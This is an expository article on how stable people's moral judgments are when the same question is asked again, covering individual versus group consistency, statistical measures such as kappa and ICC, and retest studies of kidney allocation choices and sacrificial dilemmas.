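# How Stable Moral Judgments Are When People and Groups Are Asked Again

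## Asking the same moral question twice

The stability of moral judgments is the degree to which people give the same answer when they are asked the same moral question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked survey participants over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependent, has waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependents, has waited 3 years, could work 40 hours a week and is obese. The choices split almost evenly between the two patients. A participant might choose Patient B one Monday, because B has more years to gain, and Patient A the next Monday, even though nothing about either patient has changed. These answers would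 leave no obvious way to tell which patient the participant thinks should get the kidney.

Several fields depend on people's answers to moral questions. Moral philosophers test general theories against judgments about particular cases, and psychologists infer lasting traits from such judgments, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* More recently, AI developers have begun to collect moral judgments from the public, hoping to build systems that decide as people think they should. All three groups usually treat an answer from one day as the person's general view.

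### Moral judgments and how researchers collect them

A moral judgment is a person's answer to a question about what is right, wrong or ought to be done in a described case. In the kidney choice, for example, participants say which patient *should* get the organ, and a bad choice would harm the patients, not the participant. Moral judgments differ from tastes in that two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but a person who calls capital punishment immoral today and not immoral tomorrow, having learned nothing new, can be accused of inconsistency.

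A judgment about a case is also narrower than a moral value such as equality or honesty. Someone may consistently believe that both years of life and time on the waiting list matter, yet weigh them differently from week to week. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) allows for this by distinguishing the values people hold from how they apply them. Unstable judgments therefore do not prove that values are unstable, but they are evidence that values do not reliably settle particular cases, which is the conclusion that interests Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong.

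Computer scientists tend to write about "moral preferences" where philosophers would write about judgments. They use the term "preference elicitation" for asking people to choose, rate or rank options to infer what they value. The usual format is the pairwise comparison. The researcher picks a few features that might matter morally, such as years of life gained or number of dependents, and makes up pairs of cases that differ on them. The participant chooses one case from each pair. After several dozen choices, the researcher fits a model that gives each feature a weight. The model adds up the weighted features of each case and predicts that the participant will choose the case with the higher total.

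Suppose a participant awards one point for each year of life gained, four for each dependent and two for each year on the waiting list, and ignores working hours and body weight. In the opening pair, Patient A scores 10 + 4 + 10 = 24 and Patient B scores 20 + 0 + 6 = 26, so she gives the kidney to B. She doesn't have to do these sums in her head, or be a utilitarian, since the features can include a patient's past crimes as well as the benefit of the operation. The weights are useful because they also predict her choices in pairs she has never seen.

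Developers want those predictions because they hope to bring the views of stakeholders (the people who use an AI system or are affected by its decisions) into systems that set priorities among patients or steer autonomous vehicles. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) applies preference elicitation to the allocation of hearts.

Boerstler and colleagues report that surveys for this purpose almost always question each participant only once, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes one-time elicitation as the standard approach. Part of the reason is that much AI research, as *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues, treats preferences as fixed in advance and merely revealed by choices, which would make asking again a waste of time. Practical limits also discourage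 repetition. An accurate model of one person may take a great many comparisons, which tire the participant and use up the budget, and every repeated pair takes the place of a new one that could have improved the model. A retest days later also requires persuading the same people to come back.

Psychologists have long expected questionnaires to show test-retest consistency, which is how closely answers to the same question agree when researchers ask it again under the same conditions. Here, "the same question" means a case with the same morally relevant features. Researchers may move Patient A from the left of the screen to the right, or rename the characters in a story, so that participants judge the case afresh instead of recalling their earlier answer.

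### The person and the group

Whether individuals repeat their answers is a separate question from whether a group repeats its overall answer. At the individual level, researchers compare each person's answers with that person's earlier ones. At the aggregate level, they compare two summaries of the group, which can be the share choosing Patient B, a mean rating, a ranking of priorities or a set of fitted weights.

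The two can come apart completely. In the invented example below, 100 people choose between the kidney patients in two successive weeks.

| | Chose A in week 2 | Chose B in week 2 | Week 1 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A in week 1 | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Chose B in week 1 | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Week 2 total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

In the first week, 60 people choose Patient B and 40 choose Patient A. In the second week, 58 choose B and 42 choose A. The totals barely change, but 14 people switch from one patient to the other, which is called a reversal. Gross change is the number of people who switched, in this case 14. Net change is what remains after opposite switches cancel. Eight people switched to A and six to B, so A gained two.

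The totals alone tell us little about how many people changed their answers. If 40 people choose A one week and 42 choose it the next, anywhere from 2 to 82 people could have switched. Two opinion polls with different respondents would give only these totals, and more careful polling would not narrow the range. Only a survey that returns to the same people can show how many gave each pair of answers.

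A group's majority verdict can also change when almost all of its members keep the same answer. If 51 of 100 people had chosen B in the first week and two of them had then switched to A, the majority would have changed from B to A even though the other 98 people kept their answers.

Whether individual or group stability matters more depends on how the answers will be used. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, distinguish tools that assist one individual, where the model should reflect that person's judgments, from tools that serve several people, where developers first combine everyone's answers. A hospital drafting a single allocation policy might accept 14 reversals in 100 if the majority view stayed the same. A stable majority would not help a doctor whose decision aid had learned answers she would have changed a week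 later. Few studies measure both kinds of stability on the same moral questions, and a finding about one is poor evidence about the other.

### Why an answer may change

Between the two Mondays at least five different things could have happened to the participant who chose B and then A.

She may have misread a line or pressed the wrong button, giving an answer that didn't reflect her view, even though she still scored B at 26 and A at 24. Researchers include checks to catch inattention. Boerstler and colleagues, for example, mixed in pairs in which one patient would supposedly *lose* years of life through the transplant. Such checks identify people who are not reading at all, but do little to catch a careful participant whose mind wanders once in sixty questions.

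Or the case may have been a close call. If she gave three points for each year of waiting instead of two, both patients would score 29. She would still have to choose one, so almost anything could decide her answer. Some people in this position are torn between weighty considerations on each side, while others are indifferent and would happily toss a coin. Boerstler and colleagues note that an indifferent person's way of deciding may be perfectly stable even when their answers alternate, but add that the patients are unlikely to be indifferent to the outcome.

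A passing mood or a change of surroundings could also explain why an answer changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention tiredness, drink and a smelly rubbish bin next to the computer, but cite contrary evidence for each. The survey itself is part of the surroundings, since its wording and question order can influence answers. Kanwal and Tran regard every act of elicitation as an intervention in the preference it is meant to record. Timing may matter too. According to *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), immediate judgments depend on whatever is most salient, while later ones can take into account consequences that were not yet visible. This kind of change differs from others in that it should fade when the circumstances that caused it pass.

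Some changes of view last. Suppose waiting time now matters more to her, and she gives each year four points. Patient A then leads by 34 to 32, and will still lead next month. People's views can change in this way without their being able to say why. Kanwal and Tran point to ageing, new roles in life and the act of choosing, since people often value an option more after they have chosen it. Someone new to kidney allocation may have had no settled view to begin with. Keswani and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on active learning, stress that people form preferences about unfamiliar problems by making decisions about them, so the first few answers may be a poor guide to later ones.

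Finally, she may have revised her judgment for reasons. Perhaps a friend argued that a waiting list amounts to a promise to those who join it, or she noticed that her first choice clashed with a principle she accepts. Such a revision will often last, as drift does, but it differs from drift because she changed her answer in response to a consideration that bears on the case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say that philosophers would generally welcome this sort of instability. Whether an AI system should follow it or any of the other changes is a separate, normative question.

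A changed answer does not show which of the five occurred, because the researcher sees the same B followed by an A in every case. Even a long run of choices can fail to settle the question. A participant who gradually attends to fewer features may be getting tired, or may have worked out what she really cares about. Keswani and colleagues conclude in *Moral Change or Noise?* that choices alone do not contain enough information to distinguish the two.

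Asking a third time helps somewhat. If the answer goes back to B, a lasting change is less likely, and if it stays at A, a momentary slip is less likely. But a third answer cannot separate drift from reasoned revision, since both persist, and someone evenly split between A and B may give any sequence of answers. Asking people to explain themselves gets closer to the cause, which is one attraction of interviews. But people often misjudge what moved them, and asking for a reason may prompt the revision that the researcher hoped to observe without influencing.

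An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. Someone who tosses a fair coin on both Mondays will match her earlier answer half the time.

### Two kinds of aggregation

The invented table combines a hundred participants' answers to one question. Researchers also combine one person's answers to many questions, and the result can look just as steady for quite different reasons.

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can save several people by letting or making another die. Suppose a man judges six of these dilemmas and approves of the sacrifice in the first, second and third. A week later he approves in the first, second and fourth. He has reversed himself on two of the six dilemmas, but his score is three out of six both times, so a psychologist measuring his general leaning towards sacrifice would find no change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that influences on single judgments may average out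 in this way across a series. Fitting weights also aggregates judgments, since it reduces dozens of choices to a few numbers that a single odd answer changes little. Developers who fit weights for each participant and then pool the participants aggregate a second time.

Adding people and adding questions remove different kinds of disturbance. A bad mood may affect every answer a person gives that day, so adding questions to the session will not remove its effect, but adding people probably will if their moods differ. A confusingly worded pair pushes everyone the same way, so more participants would only make the distorted result look more precise, while a wide range of other pairs would dilute the distortion. If a widely reported death on the waiting list moves most participants in the same direction between two surveys, neither procedure will cancel the shift.

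Combining people's judgments also has a drawback that more data cannot reduce. Boerstler and colleagues warn that it can dilute minority opinion where people differ a lot. In the table, 34 people chose Patient A both times. Their answers were as consistent as the majority's, but a system that simply follows the majority on this pair would give the kidney to Patient B.

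## How consistency is measured for a person and for a group

The simplest measure of individual consistency is the reversal rate, the share of people who switch sides between two occasions. It was 14% in the invented table of 100 people choosing between the kidney patients, so 86% gave the same answer in both weeks.

Ratings need a more careful count, because someone who moves from 6 to 7 on a seven-point scale has changed her answer without changing sides. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used a scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" at the midpoint. They call any change of rating a shift. They call a shift across the midpoint a reversal, a shift onto it a rejection of the earlier view, and a shift off it the adoption of a view.

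### Scoring a person's answers

Researchers who put the same question many times can score each person separately. Boerstler and colleagues do this with response stability:

response stability = answers that match the person's most common answer / all of the person's answers

Someone who picks Patient B on 8 Mondays out of 10 scores 80%. The score cannot fall below 50%, because one of the two patients must get at least half of the choices.

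The average for the choice between Patients A and B was 86.4%. It is tempting to conclude that a typical participant had a 13.6% chance of changing her answer from one occasion to the next, but 13.6% is the chance that a single answer departs from her usual one. Two answers disagree when exactly one of them departs. If s is her stability and her answers are independent of each other, the chance of a disagreement is

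s(1 − s) + (1 − s)s = 2s(1 − s)

For s = 0.864 this comes to 23.5%. (The same wobble limits how accurately any AI model could predict her answers.)

The 23.5% figure applies to someone whose stability is exactly 86.4%, but participants varied around that average, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. This variation lowers the expected rate of disagreement. For example, a perfectly stable person and a person with a stability of 73% also have an average stability of about 86%. The first never disagrees with herself and the second does so 39% of the time, so their average disagreement rate is about 20%. The expected rate is 2m(1 − m) − 2v, where m is the mean stability and v is its variance, which gives about 19% for this kidney choice. So a study that reports 14% reversals between two occasions and a study that reports 86% response stability have found different amounts of inconsistency.

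Low scores are also easy to misread. Response stability is the share of a person's answers that fall on the side they chose more often, so even random answers usually score above 50%. People who answered by tossing a fair coin would average about 62% over ten occasions and 59% over twenty. Over two occasions they would average 75%, since their answers would either match (100%) or not (50%). A stability of 75% is therefore well above chance after twenty answers but no better than chance after two.

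For ratings and questionnaire scores, psychologists usually report the test-retest correlation, r:

r = covariance of first and second scores / (standard deviation of first scores × standard deviation of second scores)

The correlation between first and second ratings is high when the people who gave high ratings the first time also gave high ratings the second time. If five people rate an act 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a week later rate it 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is 1, although nobody has repeated their answer. To get one figure for several dilemmas, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong converted each correlation to Fisher's z, which is ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], averaged the results and converted the average back. The conversion spreads out values near 1, where equal increases in r represent unequal improvements in consistency.

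The intraclass correlation (ICC) can take account of a common shift such as the one-point rise in the example. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, write it as a ratio of variances:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

The variance between sessions comes from movement that the whole sample shares, while error variance comes from people moving in different directions. In the example, the variance between the five people is 2.5, the variance from their common rise is 0.5, and the error variance is zero, so the ICC is 2.5/3.0 = 0.83.

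Some versions of the ICC leave out the variance between sessions. They measure what statisticians call consistency, as opposed to absolute agreement, and would equal 1 for the five raters. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, recommend absolute agreement for retests, because researchers start by expecting that people have not changed, and a general rise in scores would contradict that. Computing both versions is more informative. According to Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, a consistency ICC larger than the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of systematic error, which in a retest means that scores have shifted across the sample as a whole.

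When the answers are choices, the usual coefficient is Cohen's kappa. Some agreement would occur even if people's second answers had nothing to do with their first, and kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the kidney table, 40% chose Patient A in the first week and 42% in the second. If the two weeks' answers were unrelated, 0.40 × 0.42 = 16.8% of people would choose A twice and 0.60 × 0.58 = 34.8% would choose B twice, so 51.6% would repeat their answer by chance. The observed agreement was 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.516)/(1 − 0.516) = 0.71. A kappa of 0 means people repeated their answers no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means everyone repeated their answer.

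### Why consensus lowers the coefficients

Suppose 200 people answer a much less divisive question twice. Each time, 190 choose B and 10 choose A, but five people switch in each direction. They change their answers far less often than the people in the kidney table, yet kappa is lower.

| | 60/40 question | 95/5 question |
|---|---|---|
| People who reversed | 14% | 5% |
| Observed agreement | 86% | 95% |
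| Chance agreement | 51.6% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| First-time A choosers who chose A again | 85% | 50% |

When almost everyone chooses B, chance alone produces over 90% agreement. That leaves little room for agreement beyond chance, so each reversal lowers kappa sharply. If all ten A choosers had switched to B and ten B choosers had switched to A, 90% of people would still have repeated their answer, but kappa would be slightly negative. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* calls this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

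Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* how much kappa can depend on how common each answer is. In their example, two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed nearly all of them. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, keeping the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. The same arithmetic applies when one person is asked twice.

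A low kappa can reflect real instability. In the 95/5 question, only half of the people who chose A did so again, so an interviewer could not assume that someone who chose A held a settled view. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each answer. This is twice the number of people who gave that answer both times, divided by that doubled number plus the number of people who switched. For the 95/5 question, it is 97% for B and 50% for A. They also describe an adjusted kappa, equal to twice the observed agreement minus 1, which ignores how common each answer is. It would be 0.72 for the 60/40 question and 0.90 for the 95/5 question. These values rank the two questions' consistency in the same order as the reversal rates, but they hide the instability among people who chose A. The reversal rate and the two separate agreement figures are together more informative than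 either kappa.

The ICC depends on the sample in a similar way. Suppose each person's ratings of an act vary from week to week with an error variance of 1. If the act is divisive and usual ratings have a variance of 3 across people, the ICC is 3/4 = 0.75. If nearly everyone condemns the act and that variance is only 0.5, the ICC is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, even though individuals are just as steady.

Hedge and colleagues found this pattern in laboratory tasks that psychologists had long considered dependable. In one, students indicated which way an arrow pointed while the arrows above and below it pointed in the same direction or the opposite one. People are reliably slower when the arrows conflict. The researchers tested 47 students twice, three weeks apart, and measured their speed when the arrows matched and how much conflict slowed them down. The measurement error was smaller for the slowing (15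 milliseconds) than for speed with matching arrows (24 milliseconds). The slowing nevertheless had an ICC of only 0.40, compared with 0.74 for speed, because students differed much less in how much conflict slowed them than in how fast they were.

A task that produces a dependable average effect can be poor at ranking individuals, which Hedge and colleagues call the reliability paradox. Experimenters prefer effects that vary little from person to person, because these are easy to detect in the average and easy to replicate. But a researcher studying how individuals differ needs an effect that varies between people.

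The reliability paradox may not be a paradox. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, argues that it arises from using the word "reliability" for two things. Absolute reliability is the amount of noise in a measurement, and relative reliability is that noise compared with the differences between people. A noise variance of 30 gives a relative reliability of 0.14 if people differ with a variance of 5, and 0.87 if they differ with a variance of 200. The ease of detecting an average effect depends on the sum of the two variances, while relative reliability depends on their ratio, so neither can be worked out from the other. Krajcsi adds that nobody knows whether robust effects are usually unreliable, because the studies that report this pattern mostly chose tasks scored as a difference between two conditions, and such scores tend to be less reliable than the measurements that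 go into them. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) points out that poor measurement also shrinks the observed differences between groups.

Different measures of consistency can also give conflicting results for moral judgments. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest, 8% of participants reversed their judgment of a dilemma named Transplant and 12% reversed their judgment of one named Baby. Fewer people also changed their rating of Transplant at all (30% against 51%). Yet Transplant had the lower test-retest correlation, 0.61 against 0.74. People who reversed on Transplant moved further, by 4.6 points on average against 3.4, and a few large changes have a large effect on a correlation because it depends on squared distances. Most participants probably also rated Transplant near the same end of the scale, which would have lowered the correlation further. The reversal rate is more useful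 for finding which verdicts people would stand by, and the correlation is more useful for ranking people by their attitude to sacrifice.

### Comparing group summaries

For a single question, the basic aggregate measure is the change in a share or a mean. In the kidney table, with eight people moving to Patient A and six moving away, it was 2 points. Because the same people answered both times, only the 14 who switched contribute to the uncertainty of this change, and its standard error is

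√[(8 + 6) − (8 − 6)²/100] / 100 = 3.7 points

The difference between two separate samples of 100 people would have a standard error of about 7 points. McNemar's test checks whether more people moved one way than the other. With 8 people moving one way and 6 the other, the test statistic is (8 − 6)²/(8 + 6) = 0.29, which is below the threshold of 3.84, so a net change this small is no evidence that the group has moved. For mean ratings, a paired t-test checks for a net change by dividing the average individual change by its standard error.

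When a survey has many questions, researchers can also average the answers to each question in each wave and correlate the two sets of averages. These correlations are often very high, sometimes because the questions differ widely in approval rather than because opinion is steady. Suppose that in each wave, noise shifts the share of people approving on each question with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the questions range from near-universal approval to near-universal condemnation, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation will be about 625/(625 + 25) = 0.96. If the questions are all about equally divisive, with a standard deviation of 5 points, it will be about 0.5. The correlation also doesn't detect uniform shifts in opinion, so a ten-point fall in approval on every question would not lower it.

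Spearman's rank correlation has a related weakness, because it can stay high when the top-ranked item changes. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/[k(k² − 1)], where k is the number of items and d is the number of places each item has moved. If the public ranks five priorities twice and the top two swap places, the correlation is still 0.9, but a government that could afford only the top priority would now fund a different one.

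Fitted weights are harder to compare. The Bradley-Terry model, which Boerstler and colleagues used for kidney choices, turns the difference between two patients' scores into a probability:

log(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = score of A − score of B

The participant in the earlier example, with weights of 1 for a year of life gained, 4 for a dependent and 2 for a year of waiting, scored Patient A at 24 and Patient B at 26. If her points are in the model's units, she chooses B with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. Suppose that a month later she is more distracted, and a new set of choices gives weights of 0.5, 2 and 1. Because every weight has halved, she now chooses B only 73% of the time. Her priorities have not changed, since a dependent is still worth four years of life to her, but her choices are noisier.

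To test whether a group's weights are equal in two waves, analysts fit one model in which both waves share the same weights and another in which each wave has its own. Twice the difference between the models' log-likelihoods, which measure how well each model fits, follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are weights to compare, if the weights are equal and the answers independent. Analysts sensibly first let all the weights of one wave grow or shrink by a common factor, so that they do not mistake extra noise for new priorities. They must also account for many answers coming from the same person, for example by resampling whole participants instead of single choices.

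To measure one person's consistency, Boerstler and colleagues fit a separate model to each of the participant's sessions and compare the models' predictions rather than their weights. Model stability is how often two of these models choose the same patient across every possible pair of patients. Two models fitted to a few dozen choices each will sometimes disagree even if the participant follows a fixed rule, so the researchers also ran the procedure on answers generated by such a rule to see how much agreement perfect consistency would produce.

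Group averages can stay nearly the same between surveys even when individual agreement is poor. Moolla, Schneider and Marten (2025), in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, asked 220 people in Germany to judge, twice and two weeks apart, how bad it would be to live with problems such as pain, loneliness or exhaustion. From the answers, the researchers calculated how much each of 36 problem levels takes away from the value of full health. Individual agreement was poor for 23 of the 36 values, with ICCs below 0.40, and moderate for 12. The group averages differed by only 0.004 on average between the two surveys, compared with an average value of 0.08. None of the 36 paired t-tests was significant. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, which compare whole distributions instead of means, showed one significant difference, where about two would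 be expected by chance.

These tests could not have proved that the averages were equal, since a small study can miss a real change. The tiny differences between the averages are better evidence that they were stable. Moolla and colleagues think that individual variations cancelled out, but also that the narrow range of values contributed to the low individual agreement, which is the effect of similarity on the ICC described earlier. Both explanations are probably partly right. The narrow range cannot explain all the variation, since only 42% of participants ranked the same problem as the worst both times. The paper lists this figure as an aggregate result, but it compares each person's two answers. Judging one's own possible health is not a moral judgment in the sense used here, so the study shows that averages can be stable while individual answers vary, but not whether this happens with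 moral questions.

### Why groups are steadier than their members

Switches in opposite directions cancel out, and the net change is typically a smaller share of a larger group. If the 14 people who switch in the kidney table are equally likely to go either way, the net change behaves like the difference between heads and tails in 14 coin tosses, and its typical size is √14, or 3.7 people. In a group of 10,000 with the same 14% reversal rate, 1,400 people would switch, but the typical net change would be √1,400, or 37 people, which is 0.4 percentage points.

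The same reasoning gives the noise in a single survey. Let p be the chance that a particular person chooses Patient A on any one occasion. Her answer, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B, has a variance of p(1 − p). If people's departures from their usual answers are independent, the variances add up, and dividing by the number of people, n, to get a share gives

standard deviation of the group's share = √[mean of p(1 − p) / n]

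Response stability can be used directly in this formula because a person with stability s chooses A with probability s or 1 − s, and p(1 − p) equals s(1 − s) either way. If everyone had a stability of 0.864, the mean of p(1 − p) would be 0.1175. The share would then have a standard deviation of 4.8 points among 52 people, the number in Boerstler and colleagues' analysis, and 1.1 points among 1,000. Allowing for differences in stability between participants reduces these figures to 4.3 and 1.0.

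Participants in that study chose Patient A in 52.9% of cases, and Boerstler and colleagues argue that the instability of individual answers makes it hard to be certain that A was the group's choice. They would be right about a single round with 52 voters, because the standard deviation of A's share of the vote is larger than its 2.9-point margin above 50%, and roughly one round in four would favour Patient B. With 1,000 voters, fewer than one round in 200 would.

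The 52.9% pools up to 20 answers from each participant, not just one, so if all those answers were independent, the random part of the uncertainty would shrink to about one point. The choice of participants creates more uncertainty. The variance of one answer from a randomly chosen person is 0.529 × 0.471, or 0.249. Random variation in each person's own answers accounts for 0.118 of this, so about 0.13 comes from lasting differences between people. Replacing the 52 participants with another 52 would therefore typically move the share by √(0.13/52), or 5 points, even if the researchers knew everyone's usual answer exactly. Asking the same people again would not reduce this uncertainty.

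### Averaging over questions

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of a person's average over k questions when each question alone has a reliability of r:

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The average of answers to six questions, each with a reliability of 0.4, would have a reliability of 2.4/3 = 0.8. The formula follows from the ratio of variances in the ICC. If lasting differences between people have a variance of 2 and the error in each answer has a variance of 3, the reliability of one answer is 2/5 = 0.4. Averaging six answers leaves the first variance unchanged but divides the error variance by six, to 0.5, so the reliability of the average is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

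This works only if all the questions measure the same lasting trait. If people had firm views about each sacrificial dilemma, but their view of one didn't help predict their view of another, averaging would cancel out the lasting differences between people as quickly as the error. The average would then be no more reliable than a single answer. Real dilemmas probably fall somewhere in between. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 for single dilemmas, from which the formula would predict 0.91 for an average of five. They report that an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues, which averaged each participant's answers over five dilemmas, also found only 0.66. The comparison is loose, because Helzer's participants answered yes or no and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's used a seven-point scale, but it gives no reason to expect the full improvement the formula predicts. Helzer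 and colleagues called these averages "aggregated judgments", but they combined judgments across dilemmas, not across people, so the result doesn't show whether groups are stable.

The errors must also be independent, and they are not if a person's mood affects their answers throughout a session. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports on more than 250 people who completed a set of cognitive tasks over several days. Reliability improved with the number of trials, but the researchers concluded that obtaining scores as stable as a lasting trait may take more than one session. For moral judgments, too, asking thirty questions on each of two days may give a more reliable score than asking sixty on one day.

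### What averaging cannot remove

Independence between people matters even more, because a very small amount of shared error can undo the advantage of a large sample. If any two people's errors have a correlation of c, the standard deviation of the group's share becomes

√[mean of p(1 − p) × (c + (1 − c)/n)]

With the kidney figures, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation for 1,000 people from 1.1 to 3.6 points, and adding more people cannot bring it below 3.4. A correlation that small would be almost impossible to notice by comparing individuals, but a news story or a confusingly worded pair could easily produce it.

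A larger or repeated survey does not correct an unrepresentative sample. Two thirds of the people in Moolla and colleagues' analysis were patients with diabetes or rheumatic disease, and half were 65 or older, so their averages might stay the same for years without matching those of the German public. Retests can also be skewed because they include only people who come back. Of the 330 people who took the first survey, 220 remained in the analysis. Some did not return, and the researchers excluded others, mainly for answers that made no sense. Moolla and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions may have made agreement look better than it was. People who drop out may well be less careful or less sure of their views than those who finish.

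The remaining noise matters more when the vote is closer. With a response stability of 0.864, if 60% of answers favour one patient, the group needs about 47 people for that share to be two standard deviations above 50%. It needs about 560 people if the share is 52.9%, and about 18,800 if it is 50.5%.

Random switching can change a group's overall split even when everyone is equally likely to switch. Suppose 60 out of 100 people choose Patient B, the other 40 choose Patient A, and each person has a 14% chance of switching. On average, 8.4 people leave B and only 5.6 join it, because more people chose B to begin with, so B's share falls to 57.2%. For the share to stay at 60%, equal numbers must switch in each direction, so the minority must switch at a higher rate. If seven people switch each way, that is 17.5% of those who chose A but only 11.7% of those who chose B.

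If 14% of the people on each side switched answers in every new wave, B's lead over an even split would shrink by 28% each time, from 10 points to 7.2 and then to 5.2. Random errors do not usually cause such a decline, because they already affect the first survey. If 60% of people usually favour B and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time, every survey will show B at about 57.2%. In a large sample, the result would be almost identical each time but would always understate the majority. The same effect overstates small minorities. If 5% of people usually favour A and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 5% of the time, A will appear to have 9.5% support, and half of those who choose A on a given day will be people who usually favour B.

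## Retests of moral dilemmas and moral questionnaires

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured how often people change a moral judgment when nothing about the case has changed. They asked participants to judge six sacrificial dilemmas in three online sessions, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, participants rated whether someone should cause one person's death to save five others.

The cases differ in how the death comes about. Rehren (2020) gives the full texts in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, an earlier analysis of the same surveys. In Shark, a man on a pier can make noises that draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards one. In Gas, a visitor to a chemical plant can push a switch that sends poisonous gas into a room with one worker instead of a room with five. In Footbridge, a man can push a stranger in front of a runaway railway car. In Transplant, a surgeon can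 cut a patient's artery during routine surgery and use his organs for five others. In Expedition, a hostage can cut a fellow hostage's throat in exchange for a guard's help in escaping. In Baby, a mother can smother her crying baby to keep soldiers from finding everyone in the cellar.

Each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order every time, so reordering cannot explain why answers changed. The researchers also hid an attention check among the cases, a story that read like another dilemma but ended with an instruction to select a particular answer. They recruited 461 people, of whom 288 passed the checks in the first two sessions and 241 in all three. Of the 356 who came back for the second session, 68 failed its check, although all of them had passed one a week earlier. Attention evidently also varies from week to week, and some of those who passed probably skimmed a few dilemmas.

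| Dilemma | Changed rating, 1st to 2nd session | Reversed | Correlation | Changed rating, 2nd to 3rd session | Reversed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 55% | 16% | 0.62 | 44% | 17% | 0.68 |
| Gas | 56% | 20% | 0.55 | 52% | 16% | 0.65 |
| Footbridge | 48% | 10% | 0.72 | 39% | 7% | 0.85 |
| Transplant | 30% | 8% | 0.61 | 26% | 6% | 0.69 |
| Expedition | 55% | 16% | 0.66 | 50% | 15% | 0.74 |
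| Baby | 51% | 12% | 0.74 | 46% | 10% | 0.77 |
| All six | 49% | 14% | 0.66 | 43% | 12% | 0.74 |

Between the first two sessions, participants changed about half of their ratings. About half of those changes were only in strength, such as a move from "definitely should" to a milder rating on the same side of the midpoint. Participants crossed the midpoint in 14% of cases, left it in 6% and moved onto it in 5%.

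The average reversal was 3.6 points on a scale from 1 to 7, where the smallest possible reversal is two points, from 3 to 5 or back. Many of the people who reversed must therefore have given a fairly firm rating at least once. This counts against the idea that they were all close to "neither" both times, though someone torn between two weighty considerations might firmly favor a different side each week.

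Judgments were somewhat steadier over the second interval. Among the 241 people who completed all three sessions, the correlation was 0.67 over the first interval and 0.74 over the second, so dropout does not explain the improvement. Answering the questions may have made their views firmer, or they may have remembered more of their earlier answers. The confidence intervals overlap, so part of the difference may also be chance.

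### Whose judgments changed

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the 14% reversal rate in their study came mostly from many people changing a few judgments each, rather than from a few people reversing on almost everything. Between the first two sessions, 46% of participants reversed on none of the six dilemmas, 33% on one, 16% on two and 5% on three or more.

Reversals were uncommon on every dilemma, so most people would have few of them even if everyone were equally steady. If everyone had the same chance of reversing on a given dilemma (20% for Gas, 8% for Transplant and so on), and reversals on different dilemmas were independent, about 41% of people would have no reversals, 40% would have one, 16% two and 4% three or more. The observed figures are close to these, with slightly more people at both extremes. This suggests that some people were slightly less steady than others, but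 discarding the least steady participants would leave most of the reversals in place.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also considered whether people had become more confident in their judgments, which would have moved ratings towards the ends of the scale. Of the changes that neither crossed nor touched the midpoint, 45% were towards an end and 55% were towards the midpoint, which does not support this explanation. Greater confidence would also not explain why someone changed sides.

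### Did people change their minds for reasons?

Participants' reversals would be easier to defend if they had thought of a better argument than if they had no reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for evidence of reasoned change in three ways.

The first test was whether changes lasted. People who had changed their rating of a dilemma between the first two sessions were much more likely than others to change it again. This would be unexpected if they had changed because they found a good argument, since they should normally still accept that argument a week later. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of a second change were about 3.1 times as high for people who had already changed once, and for reversals they were 4.9 times as high. In Rehren's earlier analysis of the same surveys, the figure for reversals was 7.6.

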